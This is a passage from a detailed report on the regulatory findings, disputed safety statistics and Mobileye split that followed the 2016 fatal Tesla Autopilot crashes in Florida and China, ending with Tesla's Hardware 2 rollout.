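NHTSA, which can order recalls, opened an investigation on 28 June 2016 into whether 43,781 Teslas had a safety defect. It closed the case on 19 January 2017 without finding one. It found that emergency braking had performed as designed and matched what other carmakers offered, and that Autopilot required the driver's full attention. NHTSA added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

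The NTSB determines why accidents happen and how to prevent them, but it can only make recommendations. In the report it adopted on 12 September 2017, it concluded that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting him stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against.

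Both conclusions can be true because a product can work as designed and still have a design that helps cause an accident. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, agreed that the system had worked as designed, but thought it "gave far too much leeway to the driver", as quoted in Jalopnik's *Two Years On, A Father Is Still Fighting Tesla Over Autopilot*.

NHTSA and the NTSB disagreed about Tesla's safeguards against misuse. Under US law, a risk from foreseeable misuse may count as a defect, so NHTSA ordered Tesla to explain what misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered drivers who stopped paying attention or fell asleep. NHTSA called distraction of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable", and accepted that Tesla had dealt with any unreasonable risk. The NTSB found that Autopilot's monitoring of the steering wheel did not effectively keep drivers engaged. The car detected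 Brown's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes he used Autopilot, which is strong evidence for the NTSB's view.

NHTSA gave Tesla credit for the lockout in Version 8.0. The NTSB also considered the update but objected that drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. It asked Tesla and five other carmakers to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find better ways to sense whether a driver is paying attention.

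Board member Christopher Hart went further in a statement that Sumwalt joined. He argued that carmakers were introducing automation "because we can", without enough thought for how people behave. He disliked the last step in the warning sequence, in which the car stops, because stopping in a fast lane may cause another crash. He also criticised the name Autopilot, which NHTSA had treated as outside its investigation.

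### The 40% figure

In its closing report, NHTSA also calculated that the Teslas' crash rate fell by almost 40% after Autosteer was installed. Tesla promoted this figure, according to Claims Journal (2019). NHTSA divided the number of crashes in which an airbag deployed by the miles driven, before and after installation. It included all miles, whether or not Autopilot was on, so the figure could not measure how safe Autopilot was while in use.

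NHTSA did not publish the data behind the rates. Quality Control Systems Corp., a small Maryland company, requested it in February 2017, but NHTSA refused, saying that releasing the data could harm Tesla's competitive position. The company sued and received the data in November 2018. Its analysis, *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), groups the cars by how much of their mileage was known.

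| Mileage data | Cars | Crashes before | Million miles before | Crashes after | Million miles after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 | 64 | 52.8 |
| Gap around installation | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 | 45 | 63.2 |
| Nothing before installation | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 |
| Treated as sold with Autosteer | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 | 192 | 235.9 |

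In the bottom row, the crash rate falls 39%, from 1.33 per million miles before Autosteer to 0.81 after. But NHTSA counted no pre-Autosteer miles for the cars in 18 of the 86 earlier crashes, which inflated the "before" rate.

Leaving out the two groups with no earlier miles reduces the fall to about 11%. Even that figure depends on NHTSA's exclusion of roughly 59 million miles, which the cars in the second row drove between the last reading before installation and the first one after it. Splitting those miles equally between the periods before and after installation, which is an arbitrary choice, would turn the fall into a rise of about 4%.

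Among the 5,714 cars with complete data, the crash rate rose by 59%, from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles. This is not good evidence that Autosteer made the cars more dangerous. Only 13% of the cars had complete data, and Quality Control Systems Corp. would not vouch for the data. In its statistical model, cars that had driven further were unexpectedly less likely to have crashed. Cars wrecked before Autosteer's release were also missing, which would make the earlier period look safer than it was. But some of the earlier miles came before Tesla had switched on automatic braking, which would make that period look worse.

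The report also cites insurance research from 2018, in which enabling Autopilot was associated with 13% fewer collision claims but had no statistically significant effect on injury or property-damage claims. By May 2018, NHTSA was calling its own crash-rate assessment "cursory". When the re-analysis came out, the agency told Autocar only that it was reviewing the findings.

### One death in 130 million miles

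In "A Tragic Loss", Tesla said Brown's death was the first known fatality in just over 130 million miles driven on Autopilot. It compared this with one death every 94 million miles for all vehicles in the United States. Tesla also claimed a "statistically significant improvement in safety" when drivers supervised the system.

One death is too few to support that claim. At the national rate, 130 million miles would produce about 1.4 deaths on average, and there would be one or none about 60% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the death rate runs from one every 23 million miles to one every 5 billion. Tesla may have had other crash data in mind, but its post included none.

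The comparison was also uneven. Tesla recommended Autopilot for highways, where deaths per mile are lower than on other roads, while the national figure covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles and old cars. Senator Markey's office later objected to Tesla's figures for Full Self-Driving on similar grounds, saying that the average car on American roads is much older than the average Tesla. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require carmakers to report crashes and miles driven with systems like Autopilot on, to allow fairer comparisons.

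### The earlier death in China

Brown may not have been the first to die using Autopilot. On 20 January 2016 Gao Yaning, aged 23, was driving his father's Model S on a motorway in Hebei province when it hit the back of a road sweeper, killing him. Police found no evidence of braking and held him mainly responsible. His father sued Tesla that July, and the case became public in September. According to Fortune (2016), Tesla then said it had "no way of knowing" whether Autopilot was on, because the damage had stopped the car from sending its data.

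In February 2018 the family's lawyer told Jalopnik that Tesla's headquarters had handed over a document decoding the car's memory card, and that it showed Autopilot was on. Chinese state television reported that Tesla had confirmed this, according to ECNS's *Tesla confirms 'Autopilot' engaged in fatal crash in China* (2018). Yicai Global traced the report to a lawyer in the case. In its statement to Jalopnik, Tesla neither confirmed nor denied that Autopilot was on. The company said that a court-ordered examination was unfinished and that it had no reason to think Autopilot had malfunctioned.

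Autopilot was therefore probably on, though the public evidence comes mainly from one side of a lawsuit. Counting this death would change Tesla's figure to one death per 65 million miles, which is worse than the national average Tesla had used for comparison. However, two deaths are too few to establish a rate.

Mobileye's explanation for the Florida crash does not apply to this one, because the Tesla hit the sweeper from behind. In dashcam video, the vehicle ahead changes lanes and leaves the sweeper in the Tesla's path. Tesla warned in its manual that cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle in that situation, especially above 50 mph, and NHTSA listed this situation among the known limits of such systems. Tesla told the Wall Street Journal that the sweeper had been visible for nearly 20 seconds.

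## The end of the partnership, July to October 2016

### The plan for eight cameras

Less than nine months before the split, Mobileye was still describing a next generation of Autopilot built on its own chips. On the earnings call of 3 November 2015, Aviram told analysts that the next phase would put eight cameras around the car. After that, he said, only the software would change on the way to a fully autonomous vehicle.

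Cosmacelf, a Tesla owners' forum member who listened to the call, wrote in *Mobileye and Tesla* (2015) that the eight cameras would need five EyeQ3 chips, and that a single EyeQ4, the next chip in the series, would later do the same work. These are one listener's notes, though CleanTechnica's *Tesla Implementing Mobileye’s Autopilot Quicker Than Anyone Else* also relied on them. Five EyeQ3s would have drawn about 12.5 watts. The EyeQ4 was not due in production cars until 2018, so a carmaker using five EyeQ3s could have started about two years earlier.

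According to the same notes, Mobileye had two production agreements for semi-autonomous driving in 2016. Cosmacelf presumed that one was with Tesla. Another forum member quoted Shashua as saying in March 2015 that General Motors and Tesla would both have new launches by 2016.

On the call, Aviram also praised Tesla for being willing to "push the envelope" faster than any other carmaker. Shashua used the same phrase ten months later to criticize Tesla.

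### Signs that Tesla wanted its own system

Musk wrote in 2013 that Tesla would most likely develop its autopilot itself, so Mobileye's role may always have been temporary. The first strong public sign of this came in December 2015, when George Hotz told Bloomberg Businessweek that Mobileye's technology was "absurd" and that he would beat it with off-the-shelf electronics. Hotz, the first person to hack an iPhone, had built a self-driving car in his garage.

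The magazine also quoted emails between Hotz and Musk. Musk suggested that Hotz work at Tesla and offered a multimillion-dollar bonus that "pays out as soon as we discontinue Mobileye", according to Electrek. Hotz replied that he was not looking for a job and would get in touch when he had crushed Mobileye. Korosec (2015) reported in *Tesla* that Mobileye's shares fell 7% on the day the article appeared.

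Tesla replied the same day with *Correction to article* (2015). The company argued that it is fairly easy to get a machine-learning system 99% right, but that a car needs 99.9999%, or one mistake in a million instead of one in 100. It said a lone hacker or small company was extremely unlikely to achieve that. Tesla also insisted that it had designed Autopilot in-house, while calling Mobileye's chip "the best in the world at what it does".

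Tesla did not mention the emails or the bonus in this reply. It promised Mobileye only that it would keep using "the most advanced component technologies", and gave Mobileye's chip as an example. This left Tesla free to switch once it had something better.

In January 2016 Tesla confirmed that it had hired Jim Keller to lead Autopilot hardware engineering. Keller had helped design Apple's A4 and A5 chips and several of AMD's main processors. Engadget's *Tesla hires veteran from AMD, Apple to make self-driving tech* (2016) said he would not necessarily design a chip for Tesla. But Peter Bannon, who had worked with him at Apple, joined a few weeks later, followed by a group of chip designers and executives from AMD, according to Electrek's *Tesla poached a team of chip architects and execs from AMD*.

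Tesla's chip project probably began around the time Bannon arrived, in about February 2016. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019), Bannon asked Musk that year whether he was really willing to pay for a custom system. Musk asked whether they would win, and Bannon said yes. Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* puts the start in summer 2015 by counting back three years from a 2018 remark that the work had gone on for "two to three years". Counting back two years, to 2016, fits the remark equally well.

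The chip was not ready for the cars of October 2016, and any chip would have needed vision software to recognise a truck. Tesla's own software mattered more to Mobileye, but it is harder to establish when Tesla began developing it. In September 2016 Tesla said only that it had been working on the software "for some time".

### The announcement of 26 July

Shashua announced the end of the partnership on Mobileye's second-quarter earnings call. He said the company's work with Tesla would end with the EyeQ3, but Mobileye would keep supporting the cars that used the chip and was preparing a significant upgrade to their crash avoidance and steering.

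His reason was that more advanced autonomy required an extremely high level of safety, with "much at stake" for Mobileye's reputation, and closer partnerships than a supplier usually has with a carmaker (Korosec, 2016, *Mobileye Is Ending Its Relationship With Tesla on Future Self-Driving Car Tech*). His example was Mobileye's partnership with BMW and Intel, announced on 1 July, which aimed to produce self-driving cars by 2021.

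Shashua referred to the statements the two companies had made after the Florida crash but did not name the crash itself, according to Electrek's *Tesla parting ways with Mobilieye on Autopilot/Self-driving development following fatal crash*. When asked if Mobileye might work with Tesla again, he quoted Henry Kissinger's line that America has no permanent friends or enemies, only interests.

Musk replied that the split "was expected" and would not materially affect Tesla's plans. He said that supporting "hundreds of models from legacy auto companies" slowed Mobileye's engineers down, while Tesla was working on a single platform. Electrek (2016) quotes Sterling Anderson, who ran the Autopilot program, as saying that fast progress depends on integrating hardware and software tightly, which often means doing the work in-house.

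Musk's complaint has some merit, because the companies were on different schedules. Mobileye aimed for fully autonomous driving in 2020 or 2021, while Musk expected the technology to be ready around the end of 2017. Nobody met Musk's date, so Mobileye's slower schedule may have been more realistic.

Tesla accounted for little of Mobileye's revenue. *Why Mobileye Is Parting Ways With Tesla* (Ausick) puts Tesla's expected share for 2016 at about 1%, while Globes (2016) quotes Mobileye's finance chief as saying 2%. Figures from the same results, collected in *モービルアイ(MBLY)2016Q2決算と株価* (mickeykk, 2016), fit the lower number better. Mobileye expected revenue of about $347 million for the year and sold its chips for an average of $44. At that price, 1% of revenue would equal about 79,000 chips and 2% about 158,000. Tesla had equipped only 60,000 cars in the first year of Hardware 1.

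Investors were more alarmed than those sums would justify. Mobileye's shares fell almost 15% that morning, then recovered to a loss of about 6%, or roughly $650 million of market value.

### The September accusations

The argument became much more bitter on 14 September, three days after Tesla announced Version 8.0, when Shashua told Reuters that Mobileye had left because Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety". In the interview, which appeared in Fortune's *Mobileye Says It and Tesla Are Never Ever Getting Back Together* (2016), he also objected that Tesla boasted about Autopilot while telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

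Tesla responded the next day with a list of allegations, which Electrek's *Tesla responds to Mobileye’s comments on Autopilot* prints in full. Mobileye answered on 16 September in a filing with the US securities regulator, then said it would not comment further. The table sets out the main claims. A Level 4 car, mentioned in the last row, needs no human driver within certain limits, such as a mapped city.

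| Claim | The other company's public answer |
| --- | --- |
| Mobileye: Shashua raised concerns with Musk about hands-free use, in exchanges going back to May 2015 | No specific answer |
| Mobileye: after a meeting, Musk confirmed that Autopilot would be "hands on" | No specific answer |
| Mobileye: Tesla released a hands-free mode anyway | Drivers had to agree to pay attention, and the car warned them if they let go |
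| Mobileye: Tesla's response to the Florida crash ended the relationship | The real cause was Tesla's refusal to drop its own vision software |
| Tesla: Mobileye felt threatened by that software and tried to stop it | Incorrect; Mobileye knew little about it except that Tesla had "a small team" |
| Tesla: Mobileye demanded a retroactive price rise and very unfavourable terms | No specific answer |
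| Tesla: Mobileye wanted data from the cars' cameras used only to help Mobileye | No specific answer |
| Tesla: Mobileye wanted to supply Tesla's future vision processing until at least Level 4 | No specific answer |

### The disputed assurance of May 2015

No public document confirms what Musk told Shashua. Reuters could not verify that the exchanges took place, and Mobileye declined to provide evidence beyond its filing, according to Fortune's *Mobileye Says It Warned Tesla Against Enabling ‘Hands-Free’ Driving* (2016). The filing deserves more weight than a press interview because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors in a filing. Tesla had no immediate reply for Reuters. It had called Mobileye's statements inaccurate a day earlier, but Mobileye had not yet published this claim.

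Even if Musk did give the assurance, the two men may have understood it differently. Tesla could argue that it kept its word because its manual required hands on the wheel at all times. But Version 7.1 let a driver go 1 to 5 minutes without touching the wheel before the first warning, and Mobileye could argue that the car's behaviour mattered more than the manual. In September, Tesla described its warnings as "rapidly-escalating", which was at best true only once they had begun.

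Tesla also argued that other carmakers had similar rules about keeping hands on the wheel, often in cars that used Mobileye's products. It cited magazine tests in which drivers had to intervene less often with Autopilot than with rival systems. In Car and Driver's test, for example, they intervened 29 times with Autopilot and 56 times with a BMW 7 Series. But Mobileye's complaint was about drivers letting go of the wheel, and they may well do that more in a car that rarely needs correcting.

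Mobileye's public statements from before the crash only partly support its account. In November 2015 Aviram called the product lane-keeping assistance and worried about drivers who abused it. He did not say that Mobileye had warned Tesla about its design, or that Tesla had broken a promise, and he was looking forward to the next stage. His silence does not disprove the warning, because a supplier has good reason not to criticise a customer in front of analysts, but it makes it hard to believe that Mobileye already considered the hands-free mode grounds for leaving.

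Mobileye said in its filing that it had tried to gain more control over the project since Autopilot's release, and that Tesla's shifting explanations of the crash finally convinced it to end the partnership. Shashua had already given safety and reputation as reasons in July, so Mobileye did not invent them in response to Tesla's allegations in September.

### Price, data and future chips

According to Tesla, Mobileye realised in "late July" that Tesla planned to use its own vision software in future cars, and then set conditions for continuing to supply the EyeQ3. Since Shashua announced the break on 26 July, the demands, the refusal and the decision to leave would all have had to happen within days. That is possible if the companies had already been arguing for some time.

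It is also hard to believe that Mobileye learned of Tesla's intentions so late. Tesla's bonus offer to Hotz had been public since December, and its hiring of Keller since January. Mobileye may have had "little knowledge" of how good Tesla's software was, but it had plenty of reason to expect a replacement.

Mobileye replied that Tesla's allegations about its attitude to the vision work were incorrect, but it did not address the alleged demands over price, terms or data. Electrek's *Mobileye responds to the Tesla Autopilot drama again, only partly refutes claims* (2016) pointed out that Mobileye also did not answer the most serious allegation, that it had threatened to cut off chips for current cars. Mobileye did write that it left after "failing agreement on necessary changes in the relationship". So the companies had negotiated over new terms, and the "necessary changes" may have included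 some of what Tesla called demands.

Mobileye would have had a commercial reason to make the alleged demand about data, because Tesla could use recordings from its customers' cars to train software that would replace Mobileye's. But if Mobileye did make the demand, it must have thought the data valuable to a competitor, whereas Aviram had told analysts that Mobileye's own recordings were useless to anyone else.

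Mobileye seems not to have stopped supplying Tesla immediately. On the July call, Shashua said that EyeQ3 shipments would continue for the near future and perhaps longer, and in September Electrek reported that they had continued. But Krisher (2016) wrote in *Software co.: We warned Tesla about hands-free Autopilot use* that Mobileye had stopped supplying Tesla a few weeks earlier. Tesla kept building Hardware 1 cars until October, but it could have used chips it already had in stock.

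### What each company stood to gain

Both companies had a financial interest in which account of the split people believed. Mobileye supplied 27 carmakers and held about 70% of the market for collision detection, so being associated with a fatal crash could cost it far more than Tesla's orders were worth. It was also promoting itself as a partner for driverless cars, and on 23 August it announced a joint system for 2019 with Delphi, a large parts supplier (Mobileye and Delphi, 2016). Mobileye would look better to these customers if it had left Tesla over safety than if Tesla had replaced it with an in-house team.

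Tesla was under federal investigation and a month away from launching cars without Mobileye's technology. If Mobileye had left in protest over Autopilot's safety, buyers and regulators might have doubted the safety of the replacement too. Tesla instead presented the departure as evidence that its own software threatened Mobileye's business.

Gilad Shany of Baron Capital, an investment firm that owned Mobileye shares, thought the crash had probably only hastened a break that was bound to come. He told Bloomberg, in a story carried by IndustryWeek as *Mobileye Parts Ways with Tesla*, that Tesla wanted full control of its product and wanted it to differ from everyone else's. Mobileye had to serve every carmaker and could not favour one. As a shareholder's representative, Shany had reason to play down the loss, but Musk also called the parting "inevitable" that July. This explains why the companies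 would have separated eventually, but the crash is the most obvious reason they did so in July 2016.

The two accounts agree that Mobileye made the final decision to stop. In February 2017, Musk said that Tesla had planned to run Mobileye's system and its own side by side for a while. He said Mobileye refused, which "forced us to re-spin the board", meaning redesign the car's computer board, as quoted in *Elon Musk Says MobileEye Forced Tesla Vision "Across the Rubicon"*. If so, Tesla was asking Mobileye to help train and check the system that would replace Mobileye's. Mobileye could have refused for commercial reasons while also being sincerely worried about safety.

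Musk's explanation also contradicts his statement in July 2016 that the split would have no material effect on Tesla's plans.

### Hardware 2

Tesla announced the replacement on 19 October 2016, twelve weeks after the split. Every new car would have eight cameras, a forward radar, twelve ultrasonic sensors and an Nvidia computer running Tesla's own neural networks, which the company called Tesla Vision. The new system had as many cameras as the design Aviram had described a year earlier, but used none of Mobileye's chips or software. Fortune (2016) noted that it also had no lidar, unlike Google's and Ford's driverless cars.

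Tesla titled its post "All Tesla Cars Being Produced Now Have Full Self-Driving Hardware", according to the copy in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016). The Drive reported that Musk told reporters the equipment was capable of Level 5, the highest level of driving automation. Aviram had similarly promised in 2015 that eight cameras would be enough and the rest was software. No working software existed at the time to test either claim.

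Musk ruled out retrofitting Hardware 1 cars with the new equipment, according to WNYC's *Tesla Has Begun Making All Its New Cars Self-Driving* (2016).

At first, the new cars with "full self-driving hardware" could do less than the old ones. They left the factory without automatic emergency braking, collision warning, lane holding or active cruise control, so for a time they offered less protection against a rear-end collision than a two-year-old Model S. Tesla said it would switch these features on later, after calibrating the system.

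Tesla began restoring the features in December. In February 2017 Autosteer still worked only up to 50 mph and cruise control up to 80 mph. Musk admitted to "some challenges in the transition from Mobileye", Greentech Media reported, but he said Tesla could have released high-speed steering months earlier and had held it back for testing.

By spring 2017 the new cars had roughly caught up with the older ones. In its *TSLA Q1 2017 Update Letter* (2017), Tesla listed emergency braking, automatic lane changes and Autosteer up to 80 mph on highways among the features it had added since December, though version 7.1 had allowed 90 mph on divided highways. Tesla also told shareholders that it had developed in "only a few quarters" vision technology that it previously "sourced from a third party", a fuller acknowledgement of Mobileye's part in Autopilot than it had given in September 2016.

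The larger claim about the hardware did not hold up. Tesla replaced the Nvidia computer with one built around its own chip in 2019, and in January 2025 Musk was still planning to launch unsupervised driving for the first time, in Austin that June, according to Fortune (2025). In early 2026 Tesla still called the package it sold to owners Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

Mobileye did well without Tesla at first. Its revenue rose 48.7% in 2016 to $358.2 million (Mobileye, 2017), more than it had forecast on the day of the split. Intel bought the company in 2017. By 2026 Mobileye was publicly traded again and still selling EyeQ chips, with volume up 3% in the second quarter (Benzinga, *Mobileye Global Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).
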